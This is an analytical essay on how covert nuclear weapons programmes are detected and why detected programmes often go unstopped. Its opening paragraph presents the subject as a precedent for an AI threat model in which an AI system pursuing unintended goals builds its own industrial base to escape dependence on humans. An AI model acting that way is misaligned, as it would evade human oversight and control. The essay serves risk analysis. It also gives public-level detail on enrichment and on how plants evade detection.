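# Nuclear programmes that were seen and not stopped, as a precedent for detecting a dangerous industrial buildup

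## What a nuclear weapons programme has to build

A state that wants nuclear weapons has to make the explosive material for them, which takes mines, chemical works, and either enrichment plants or reactors. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran each built this industry while foreign intelligence agencies watched, in some cases for decades. Their programmes are evidence on whether anyone will stop a large and dangerous plant that outsiders can see years before it is finished. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence assume that someone would. They reason that an AI system pursuing goals nobody intended would need its own factories, power plants and robots before it could do without human labour, and that people would notice the construction and stop it.

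### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear explosion needs atoms that split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, so that the splitting multiplies. In practice, bomb-makers use plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes the plants needed to produce each material.

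They start with the same mined uranium ore. About one part in 500 of the ore is uranium, which a mill extracts as a concentrate called yellowcake. Only about 0.7% of this uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

On the uranium route, a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which can be handled as a gas. Enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium's two main isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment methods exploit the slight difference in their mass. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins fast enough to drive the heavier molecules outwards, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Engineers therefore link many centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas up to the next and its poorer gas back down. Reaching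 90% takes some 40 to 90 stages, each usually made up of many machines working side by side. The builder also needs high-strength steel, precision bearings, magnets, vacuum pumps, special power supplies and a workshop to turn the enriched gas into metal.

The plutonium route does not require enrichment. A fuel plant shapes natural uranium into fuel, and a reactor bombards the fuel with neutrons, turning part of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239. A reactor running on natural uranium needs very pure graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons down. It makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a small reactor of 30 megawatts, running nine days in ten, yields about 10 kilograms a year, enough for one or two bombs. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. As Ferguson explains in *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs*, operators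 chop up the fuel, dissolve it in hot nitric acid and draw off the plutonium and uranium with a solvent. The chemistry is fairly ordinary, but the radiation is lethal, so operators have to work behind heavy shielding with remote-handling equipment.

The Office of Technology Assessment reports estimates of roughly two years to build a mine and mill, three to four for a small reprocessing plant, and five to seven for a reactor of several hundred megawatts.

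### Why the material takes longer than the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, pursued both routes at once. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge in Tennessee worked on three enrichment technologies in parallel, while Hanford in Washington State had the large reactors and separation plants. Most of the money went to these two sites. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, with $1.19 billion going to Oak Ridge and $390 million to Hanford. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received $74 million, or about 4%.

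Designing a bomb has become easier over time. The basic principles have been public for decades, and the United States was so sure the simplest uranium bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would work that it used one on Hiroshima without a test. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's bomb designers had been running their calculations on desktop computers. Designers can do much of their work before any bomb material exists, and a design team is harder to monitor than a factory. For these reasons, the Office of Technology Assessment treated the plants that make bomb material as the main "chokepoints" for controlling the spread of the bomb.

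Even the plants look affordable on paper. By one estimate in the same study, a minimal plutonium programme, built in the open and making about one bomb's worth a year, would cost $120 million to $300 million in 1992 prices. Designing and making the first weapons would account for only $20 million to $65 million of that. Real programmes have gone far less smoothly. Iraq secretly tried several enrichment methods during the 1980s, which the office estimated cost many billions of dollars and the political scientist Jacques Hymans put at roughly one billion. It had produced no highly enriched uranium by the time war ended the effort.

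Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seventeen projects in which a government had clearly committed itself to building the bomb. All seven early projects succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about seventeen years on average. He attributes most of the delay to political leaders who overruled their engineers, and much less of it to export controls and inspections. Three cases are a weak basis for prediction, but rivals have often had more than a decade in which to notice a programme and respond.

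Material is the slow part only until the plant is running and has built up a stock. In 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American officials thought that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in as little as a week, but would need about a year for the remaining work on the weapon. That week was Iran's "breakout time", the time a state would need to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material once it decided to. It was that short only after some two decades of building and practice.

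### One bomb's worth

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, while fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5%. The official boundary between "low" and "high" enrichment is 20%. A bomb is possible in principle from that level upwards, but at 20% it would be impractically heavy. Ferguson estimates that it would need more than 200 kilograms of uranium, compared with about 25 kilograms at weapons grade.

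The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects declared nuclear sites, uses a fixed yardstick called a "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. A bomb can be made with less, though people often take the figure for the minimum. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. The IAEA times its inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between two visits. Halving the plutonium figure would therefore mean inspecting about twice as often, on a budget that Moore describes as chronically short.

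A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year is tiny by commercial standards. Engineers measure the effort of sorting one isotope from another in separative work units. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that enriching natural uranium takes 3.4 units for a kilogram at 3%, 38 for a kilogram at 20%, and 193 for a kilogram at 90%. One bomb's worth, 25 kilograms at 90%, therefore takes a little under 5,000 units. It also takes about 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium, which means mining some 2,800 tonnes of ore. Each year, a large power reactor uses fuel that takes more than 100,000 units to enrich, so a plant big enough to supply one such reactor could make material for twenty bombs a year.

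The same figures show why diplomats argue over a few per cent of enrichment. Dividing each by the uranium-235 in the product gives about 113 units of work per kilogram of uranium-235 at 3%, 190 at 20% and 214 at 90%. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel therefore takes more than half the work of enriching it for a bomb, and reaching 20% takes nearly nine-tenths, close to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's figure of about 90%. Most of the work comes at the start because natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3% there are 32 left, and at 20% there are four.

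### The treaty bargain and its inspectors

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

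The inspections and the accounting behind them are called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. IAEA inspectors then check the operator's books against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits. These procedures don't cover mines and ore mills, and they apply in full only once the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

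In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment described three gaps in the inspection system. States outside the treaty did not have to accept full inspection, a member could accumulate bomb material under inspection and then withdraw, and inspectors had no authority to search for plants that a state had not declared. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered members an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state must agree to it. About 140 had done so when Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy wrote about the treaty's history in Asterisk.

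Safeguards are meant to detect diversion early and to deter it through the risk of detection. Even if they worked perfectly, they would only alert governments, because inspectors cannot close a plant. The agency can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but any further action is up to governments.

### Plants that serve two purposes

Nuclear plants are dual-use, meaning they can serve a civilian or a military purpose. Centrifuge plants are the clearest case, and Ferguson calls an enrichment plant that makes fuel "a latent nuclear explosive material factory". A cascade laid out for reactor fuel has many machines in few stages, while one laid out for bomb material has more stages with fewer machines in each. Depending on the design, Ferguson writes, reconnecting the machines from one layout to the other could take several days to a few weeks. An operator could also leave the pipes as they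 are and feed the product back through the plant four or five times.

Fuel left in a reactor for only a few weeks yields almost pure plutonium-239, the kind weapon designers want. Operators of power reactors normally leave fuel in for a year or more, which produces a mixture of plutonium isotopes that can still be used in a bomb, though a less predictable one. Reprocessing also has a civilian use, since some countries recycle plutonium as reactor fuel.

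The law does little to separate peaceful from military purposes. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have usually read the right to peaceful technology as covering both. Argentina, Brazil and Japan have all pursued one or the other under safeguards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes further and says that no step in the fuel cycle inherently signals an intent to build weapons.

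That is true of each step taken alone, but an analyst can still learn a good deal from the country's circumstances. By Ferguson's rule of thumb, making fuel at home pays only for a country with more than eight large power reactors. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a reprocessing plant in a country with no commercial reason for one would probably point to weapons. Such clues may convince an intelligence service, but the builder can still offer a lawful explanation, and other governments still have a reason to accept it.

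### From a sighting to a lasting halt

Between the first sign of such a plant and its permanent closure, outsiders have five things to do:

1. Detect the plant, early enough for the knowledge to be of use.
2. Judge its purpose, which a dual-use plant does not reveal by itself.
3. Decide to act, and accept what action will cost in money, alliances or lives.
4. Act, whether by cutting off supplies, imposing sanctions, striking a bargain or bombing.
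5. Keep the programme from recovering, since engineers, designs and spare machines can outlast a building.

Failure at any one step can be enough to let the builder finish. The steps also share a limited amount of time, called the intervention window, in which outsiders can both see a buildup and stop it with consequences that someone will accept. The longer they argue about what they have seen, the less of that time is left to act.

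Three programmes illustrate these steps under very different conditions. Pakistan never joined the NPT and accepts safeguards only on specified items. Centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands helped it enrich uranium. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and later left. It started with plutonium, using a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. Iran built its enrichment plants while a member of the treaty and says they were for reactor fuel. The Congressional Research Service describes the state of Iran's programme as unclear after American and Israeli air strikes in 2025 and 2026.

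## How such plants are detected, and what is missed

Outsiders can find a hidden nuclear plant by photographing it from orbit, tracing the builder's purchases, talking to people who have worked there, intercepting messages, or collecting traces of the material it handles. Most of these methods work better on reactors than on centrifuge plants, largely because a centrifuge plant can be very small.

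### A centrifuge plant for one bomb a year

Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) lists how many units each common type of centrifuge delivers per year. Dividing 5,000 by each figure gives the number of machines a builder would need to enrich that much uranium in a year.

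| Centrifuge | Units a year, per machine | Machines for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| P-1, Pakistan's early aluminium design | 1–3 | about 1,700–5,000 |
| P-2, Pakistan's improved steel design | 5 | 1,000 |
| TC-12, a European commercial design | 40 | 125 |
| American design, 12 metres tall | 300 | about 17 |

This assumes that every machine runs all year in an efficient layout. In Physics Today (2008), Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp modelled a plant of 5,904 P-1 machines fed with natural uranium. If its operators re-piped some of the cascades for high enrichment, they could make a little over 90 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, or one bomb's worth for roughly every 1,600 machines. If they left the pipes alone and fed the product back through, they would get only about 40 kilograms, or one bomb's worth for every 3,700 machines.

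A builder who already has a stock of reactor-grade uranium needs far fewer machines. In the same model, 1,968 machines fed with uranium enriched to 3.5% could make 90 kilograms a year and could fit in a 500-square-metre building.

Habib estimates that a plant starting from natural uranium and using 1,000 P-2 machines needs about 500 square metres of floor and 200 kilowatts of electricity. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives 10,000 square metres and 300 kilowatts for a plant with ten times the capacity, which is 1,000 square metres and 30 kilowatts for one bomb a year. The electricity figures differ because Habib allows 200 watts for each machine and the council about 30. By either estimate, the plant uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial building.

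Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, makes the same point by comparing centrifuge plants with the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by pumping it through porous barriers. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. According to Kemp's article in the journal International Security, a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He thought a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one, for perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014.

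Based on the National Research Council's figures, a reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year gives off about 25 megawatts of heat. That is more than a hundred times the power the centrifuge plant consumes, and the operator has to discharge the heat somewhere.

### Satellite images

Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the waste heat a reactor releases into the air or a river. Ordinary photographs show the building and often a cooling tower. In 1986, American analysts learned from steam rising from the tower at Yongbyon that North Korea's reactor was running. The National Research Council was too confident in considering it "practically impossible" to hide plutonium production. Syria put a reactor inside an ordinary-looking building with no cooling tower, as Hansen (2011) describes in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*.

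Centrifuge plants give off much less heat than gaseous-diffusion plants. Wood, Glaser and Kemp put their power consumption at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a catering building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. They concluded that infrared imaging could not find a centrifuge plant. Photographs are useful only once analysts have a rough location from another source. Habib notes that images with a resolution of one metre show the production areas at Pakistan's Kahuta plant clearly enough for analysts to estimate the scale of enrichment there.

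Commercial satellites have made such pictures available to people outside government. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes daily high-resolution coverage, and thermal sensors that can reveal reactors or enrichment plants. For a small centrifuge plant, the claim about thermal sensors is hard to reconcile with the figures in *Physics Today*. The National Research Council pointed out that a government which learned of a site from a secret source can also use a commercial photograph to make its case in public without revealing the source.

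### Purchases, people and intercepted calls

Orders for pure graphite or heavy water suggest a reactor, while orders for high-strength steel and vacuum pumps suggest centrifuges. Many of these goods are legal to sell and have innocent uses, but tracking the trade can still produce useful intelligence. Hansen, a former American intelligence official, recounts reports that in 2000 the CIA recruited a Swiss businessman to track the black market run by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge designs and parts. The businessman and his associates confirmed American suspicions about Iran and helped the agency get centrifuge parts seized on their way to Libya.

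The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what the nuclear programmes had achieved. He reports in Good Authority that the agencies judged import-heavy programmes less accurately, even though one might expect these to be easier to follow. British and American intelligence watched Khan's early purchases and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

A state may not need imports to build centrifuges. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. Such a state would need more machines than one with a modern design, but customs officers would have much less to notice.

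People are harder to do without. South Africa's secret weapons programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people, though never more than 300 at a time, and thousands more probably worked in its mines, conversion works and enrichment plants. The National Research Council thought that even an experienced state would need several hundred people for a completely hidden programme, any one of whom might talk. Kemp's figure of a few dozen technicians implies a smaller risk, but it covers only the enrichment plant. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002.

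Human sources are often the only way to learn what goes on inside a building, but their claims can be very hard to check. A German-run agent known as "Curve Ball" claimed to have conclusive evidence about Iraq's weapons. American officials still had serious doubts about him when the US secretary of state presented his information to the UN Security Council in 2003.

Intercepted messages can link suppliers, officials and sites, for reactors as well as centrifuge plants. Intercepted phone calls might also reveal a centrifuge plant by its sound, because centrifuges hum at a very steady pitch. *Nuclear Sleuthing* (Cusmariu 2006), an internal US National Security Agency note that later leaked, describes a recording from a Russian plant with a peak at 1,398 hertz, equivalent to about 84,000 turns a minute. The agency used software to search calls for a similar tone in the background. Cusmariu called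 this "a needle in a haystack", since the caller would have to be in or near the centrifuge hall. The software had found nothing convincing by the time of the note.

In a related approach, Habib calculated how far away a receiver could pick up the magnetic field of the centrifuge motors. For 1,000 unshielded machines, he got one to two kilometres. Enclosing each motor in a centimetre of aluminium cut that to between 70 and 150 metres.

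### Traces in the air and on the walls

Enrichment and reprocessing are hard to hide from inspectors who can enter the building. They wipe surfaces with filter paper, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the dust, which can reveal whether operators enriched uranium there and roughly how far. IAEA inspectors found plutonium particles at North Korea's reprocessing plant and highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge plant this way. The National Research Council thought sampling at a suspected site would very probably expose any significant enrichment or reprocessing.

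How easily an unknown site can be found from its emissions depends on the type of plant. Reactors leak small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton, and reprocessing plants release krypton-85 when operators dissolve the used fuel. Operators can trap the krypton by freezing it, but few would find that easy. Centrifuge plants leak very little, because the gas in most of the pipes is below atmospheric pressure. If a pipe cracks, air gets in and hardly any uranium gets out.

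A 1999 study for the IAEA, reported by the National Research Council, modelled 26 air-sampling stations spread over a million square kilometres of the Middle East. It considered only places close enough to roads, power lines and towns to support a secret plant. The stations would have a high chance of detecting a small reprocessing plant in 85% of those places, but a centrifuge plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year in only 2%, even if the plant leaked one gram of uranium a year, the study's highest estimate.

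To get round this, Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed searching for the conversion plants that make uranium hexafluoride, the gas a centrifuge plant needs. When the gas escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms uranyl fluoride, a dust that comes only from uranium processing. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, concluded that nobody had yet deployed a robust system and that simple countermeasures would limit what such a system could achieve. Two years later, in MIT News' *Explained*, he was still hoping that engineers would develop a detector sensitive and cheap enough to place around a whole country.

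Uranium supply is still the weakest part of a hidden centrifuge programme. Satellites can easily spot mines and mills. Wood, Glaser and Kemp wanted inspectors to track uranium hexafluoride from the plant where it is made, so that a secret cascade would be harder to feed.

### Existence, purpose and progress

An intelligence agency might know three things that are easily confused: that a site exists, what it is for, and how far the work has got. It can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

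The United States has a good record of detecting that a nuclear programme exists. The National Research Council reviewed the known programmes, from the Soviet Union's to Libya's, and found that in every case the United States had become aware of the effort fairly early. The United States had also identified key plants before they produced a significant amount of bomb material. The council concluded that a secret programme "very likely would not escape early detection". Kemp's view that centrifuges make detection "enormously difficult" concerns the centrifuge plant alone, whereas the council was assessing a whole programme, with its mines, suppliers and hundreds of staff, in a world where states declare their nuclear sites and accept inspections. The council's review also could not include any programme that was never detected.

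A plant's purpose takes longer to establish. American aircraft photographed Israel's site at Dimona during construction in the late 1950s, and by the early 1960s Washington was sure that it contained a reactor suited to making plutonium. According to the council, Israel's refusal to allow meaningful inspections removed the remaining doubts. Bollfrass found that such refusals were informative in other cases too, because they showed analysts which options a government wanted to keep open. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries intended to get the bomb. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy was poor in the late 1950s and high in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from early mistakes.

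Judging a programme's progress can be difficult even when its plants are visible. The United States identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, which used uranium from that plant. But American analysts underestimated the plant's capacity and thought it was three years from operating. They had also identified the plants behind India's programme, but India's 1974 test still surprised them.

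### Which way the estimates err

Researchers who have scored these estimates disagree about the usual direction of error. Bollfrass compared American, British, West German and East German intelligence. By his count, the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the two German services were wrong about half the time. When the agencies erred, they tended to underestimate a country's progress. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

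Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached nearly the opposite result in *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper. They examined sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and sorted American judgements of their programmes into overestimates, underestimates and correct estimates. Overestimates were much more common than either of the others. They mainly blamed the influence of policy, and to a lesser extent culture and the way the agencies were organised.

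Some of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Bollfrass scored estimates from four countries' intelligence services, whereas Montgomery and Mount assessed only American performance across a set of national programmes. An agency that was accurate about a country for years and then exaggerated once could score well in one study and badly in the other. This is a guess, and it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, adds that most forecasts of how far the bomb would spread were too pessimistic. An analyst could easily expect too many countries to seek the bomb and also underrate the few that were building it.

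Underestimating a nuclear programme leaves a government with less time to act than it believes, and overestimating one can lead to a needless confrontation, as it did with Iraq in 2003.

Bollfrass also found that the agencies judged larger and more complex programmes less accurately, and that collecting more information about them did not seem to solve the problem. Countries producing nuclear energy were especially hard to assess. A large programme is therefore harder to measure, even though it is easier to find. Stricter IAEA inspections tended to improve the estimates, even where inspectors checked only the accounts of declared plants, because their presence made secret work harder to conceal.

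### Iraq before 1991

The largest known miss was in Iraq, which intelligence agencies already suspected. Its nuclear work had drawn attention since the late 1970s, and Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981. When American aircraft began attacking Iraq in January 1991, President George H. W. Bush named its "nuclear bomb potential" as a target. The programme's purpose was hardly in doubt, but after the war inspectors found that it was much more extensive than outsiders had believed, with undeclared sites and foreign purchases that the safeguards system had largely missed.

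Some of this work used electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend beams of charged uranium atoms and the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. The method is old, inefficient and leaky. In 2005 the National Research Council still thought it highly unlikely that a state trying to hide its enrichment would choose this method unless it could not get centrifuges. Gsponer, a physicist, recalls learning as early as 1979 that Iraq was interested in building an industrial-scale plant of this type.

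Iraq also began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, recruited several disaffected German engineers, and tested a modified European design just before the 1991 war.

Iraq only just fits the council's finding that the United States identified key plants before a country had made much bomb material. Bombing and inspections stopped the programme, and both happened because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Without that war, Iraq would have had more time to make bomb material in its hidden plants.

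The discovery changed how inspectors work. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), the IAEA first used environmental sampling in Iraq after the war. The Additional Protocol followed.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog think detection tends to improve in jumps after crises. Cold War fears produced the first American spy satellites, Iraq's nuclear programme led to wider inspection powers, and the exposure of Khan's network led analysts to combine trade, shipping and other data. The technologies that help a builder hide improve more steadily, because companies develop them for other reasons. Allison and Herzog's examples include 3D printers that could make centrifuge rotors without a conspicuous factory, and AI models that could replace some of the specialists a programme would otherwise recruit.

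They express the balance as an index, RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), where *P* is a builder's ability to avoid detection at time *t* and *D* is the world's ability to detect. A negative index means detection has the advantage. They start with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, which gives −30. *P* then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, while *D* rises in steps. If *P* overtakes *D*, more governments may decide they can build in secret. If *D* stays ahead, they are more likely to develop enrichment openly under a civilian label and put off the decision about weapons.

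Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the problem, and it should not be read as a forecast. The starting values reflect a general view that detection is ahead today, but nobody has measured either quantity. How soon detection loses its lead, if it ever does, depends on the growth rates they choose. One reasonable objection is that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it. AI could also help the searchers by sorting satellite images and trade records, although they note that deliberate concealment still makes automatic detection difficult.

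Better detection would probably have changed little in many past cases. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, reports on a project that reconstructed eight cases with the help of former officials. American intelligence missed some things, including the early construction of Syria's reactor and South Africa's preparation of a test site in 1977. But a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason the United States failed to act effectively.

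## Why a state that has seen the plant may still wait

In January 1961, *Foreign Affairs* published Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?" Washington was debating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about whether anyone could catch the Soviet Union cheating. Iklé thought that a government considering breaking an agreement also asks what the others will do when they find out. If it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction, even very good inspectors will not deter it.

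Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, had already sorted the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

### What a violator has to fear

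Forty years later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) described how Iklé had rated these responses. He had little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions could work, though better on a cautious violator than an adventurous one, and that they would be hard to keep up. The injured country usually has other business with the violator, and may decide it matters more than punishing something already done. International organisations could help sustain the pressure, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses.

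Iklé doubted that sanctions would achieve much without military measures behind them. He summed up the cheater's view of measures that only restore the old balance as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheater who is caught ends up no worse off than before.

The point can be put in notation that is not Iklé's. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *G* the violator's gain if it gets away with the violation, and *S* the penalty if it does not, ignoring the expense of carrying out the violation. If nobody responds, the violator keeps *G* whether or not it is detected, so *d* is irrelevant. If the others only cancel the gain, the violator can expect (1 − *d*) × *G*, which may be small but is never negative. Deterrence requires a penalty such that *d* × *S* > (1 − *d*) × *G*. With a 90% chance of detection, *S* has to be more than a ninth of *G*. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion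 by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report, uses a framework of this kind and points to a second benefit of inspections. They can change what evasion is worth to the evader, presumably because a builder in hiding has to work on a smaller scale.

Penalties also burden the state that imposes them. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", meaning a bigger defence budget and the risk of a more intense arms race. He doubted that governments would show they were ready to make it.

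By 2001 much had changed in the enforcers' favour. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control agreements, some with their own inspection bodies. The worst offenders were now weaker states rather than the other superpower, so air strikes were a possible response. In 1992 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, which can justify the use of force. Yet Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of government.

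One reason a state may wait, according to Roberts, is that most members of a large treaty have little to fear from any particular violation. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's programme, and East Asian governments took little in Iraq's. Many allies also distrusted American evidence, especially after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts suspects that some governments found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. He concluded that the setting had changed fundamentally since 1961 but the problem "hardly at all". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had similarly observed in 1985 that technical problems in verification stay solved once solved, while political relations can reverse almost overnight.

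Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, examined four long disputes over violations, from German rearmament after the First World War to North Korea. In three of them the violator generally had much more at stake than the enforcers, and Koch and colleagues think this difference may matter more than anything else. The exception was the dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and insisted on its removal for six years until Moscow gave in. All four cases involve cheating, so they cannot show how often the fear of a response prevents it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that agreements nobody has violated are rare.

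A difference in stakes can explain why an enforcer never acts, but not why a government that cares a great deal and has the aircraft to strike might still put off the decision.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a government has found an enrichment plant in a rival state and is considering a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop the rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The choice depends on four quantities:

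- *L* is the loss the government would suffer if the rival got the bomb.
- *C* is the cost of a strike in lives, money, retaliation and damaged alliances. The government pays it whether or not the strike works.
- *p* is the probability that a strike works, meaning that it ends the programme.
- *q* is the probability that the programme, left alone, produces a bomb. For simplicity, all the doubt is about intention, so a builder that wants the bomb will get it.

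Doing nothing has an expected loss of *q* × *L*. A strike brings a loss of *C* whether or not it succeeds, and if it fails, the original danger remains, so its expected loss is *C* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss only if *p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 30, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Striking has an expected loss of 30 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the government has no reason to prefer either.

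Now suppose that a year of watching would reveal the builder's intention for certain, but that during the year the builder moves equipment underground and *p* falls to 0.4. Half the time, the government learns that the plant is harmless and loses nothing. Otherwise it learns that the builder wants the bomb and strikes, because the expected loss of 30 + 0.6 × 100 = 90 is still lower than the loss of 100 from not striking. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 45, the lowest of the three choices.

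Waiting helps only if the builder does not want the bomb, in which case it avoids an unnecessary strike and saves 30. If the builder does want the bomb, waiting raises the expected loss from 70 to 90. At even odds, waiting has the lower expected loss. Waiting and striking at once are equal when *q*, the probability that the builder wants the bomb, is 0.6, and above that a government should strike at once.

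The table shows what happens if the government keeps waiting and *p* goes on falling by 0.2 a year.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Expected loss from striking | Expected loss from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, intention unclear | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| After one year, still unclear | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| After one year, builder wants the bomb | 0.4 | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| After two years, builder wants the bomb | 0.2 | 1 | 110 | 100 |

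Once *p* falls below 0.3, *p* × *L* is less than *C*, so a strike is no longer worthwhile even when intention is certain. In this example that happens during the second year, and a government can let the intervention window close without making an obvious mistake.

At the start, any chance that the year will bring clear evidence makes waiting better than striking. If that chance is one in ten, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 50 = 49.5. Nine times in ten, the evidence does not come, and by then a strike on suspicion alone is worse than doing nothing.

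Even if the evidence comes, the government may have another good reason to delay. Suppose the builder offers talks that have a 15% chance of ending the programme peacefully. Striking has an expected loss of 90 and a year of talks has an expected loss of 85, so the government chooses talks. If the talks fail, which is much more likely, *p* will have fallen to 0.2 and a strike will no longer be worthwhile.

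The model leaves out the builder's reaction to the threat. A real builder might speed up, hide its machines or give in, and an attack might persuade a hesitant one that it needs the bomb. The model also keeps the cost of a strike at 30, though it would probably rise as the builder acquired missiles for retaliation. A strike either ends the programme or achieves nothing, so the model cannot represent one that delays the programme by five years. It also gives the government no milder options, such as stopping shipments or using leverage, the power to make a builder stop because the builder depends on the intervening state for protection, trade or supplies. Finally, it omits other would-be builders, who will learn something from whatever the government does.

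### When the builder reacts

Game theorists also model the builder's choices, with each government acting on what it expects the other to do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) starts from the observation that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms, and few from unplanned economic growth. In the paper's model, peace prevails if a rival can observe that decision perfectly, because the builder knows that arming would bring a preventive war and so does not arm. War becomes possible when the investment may go undetected, because the builder is then tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the builder is arming. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern.

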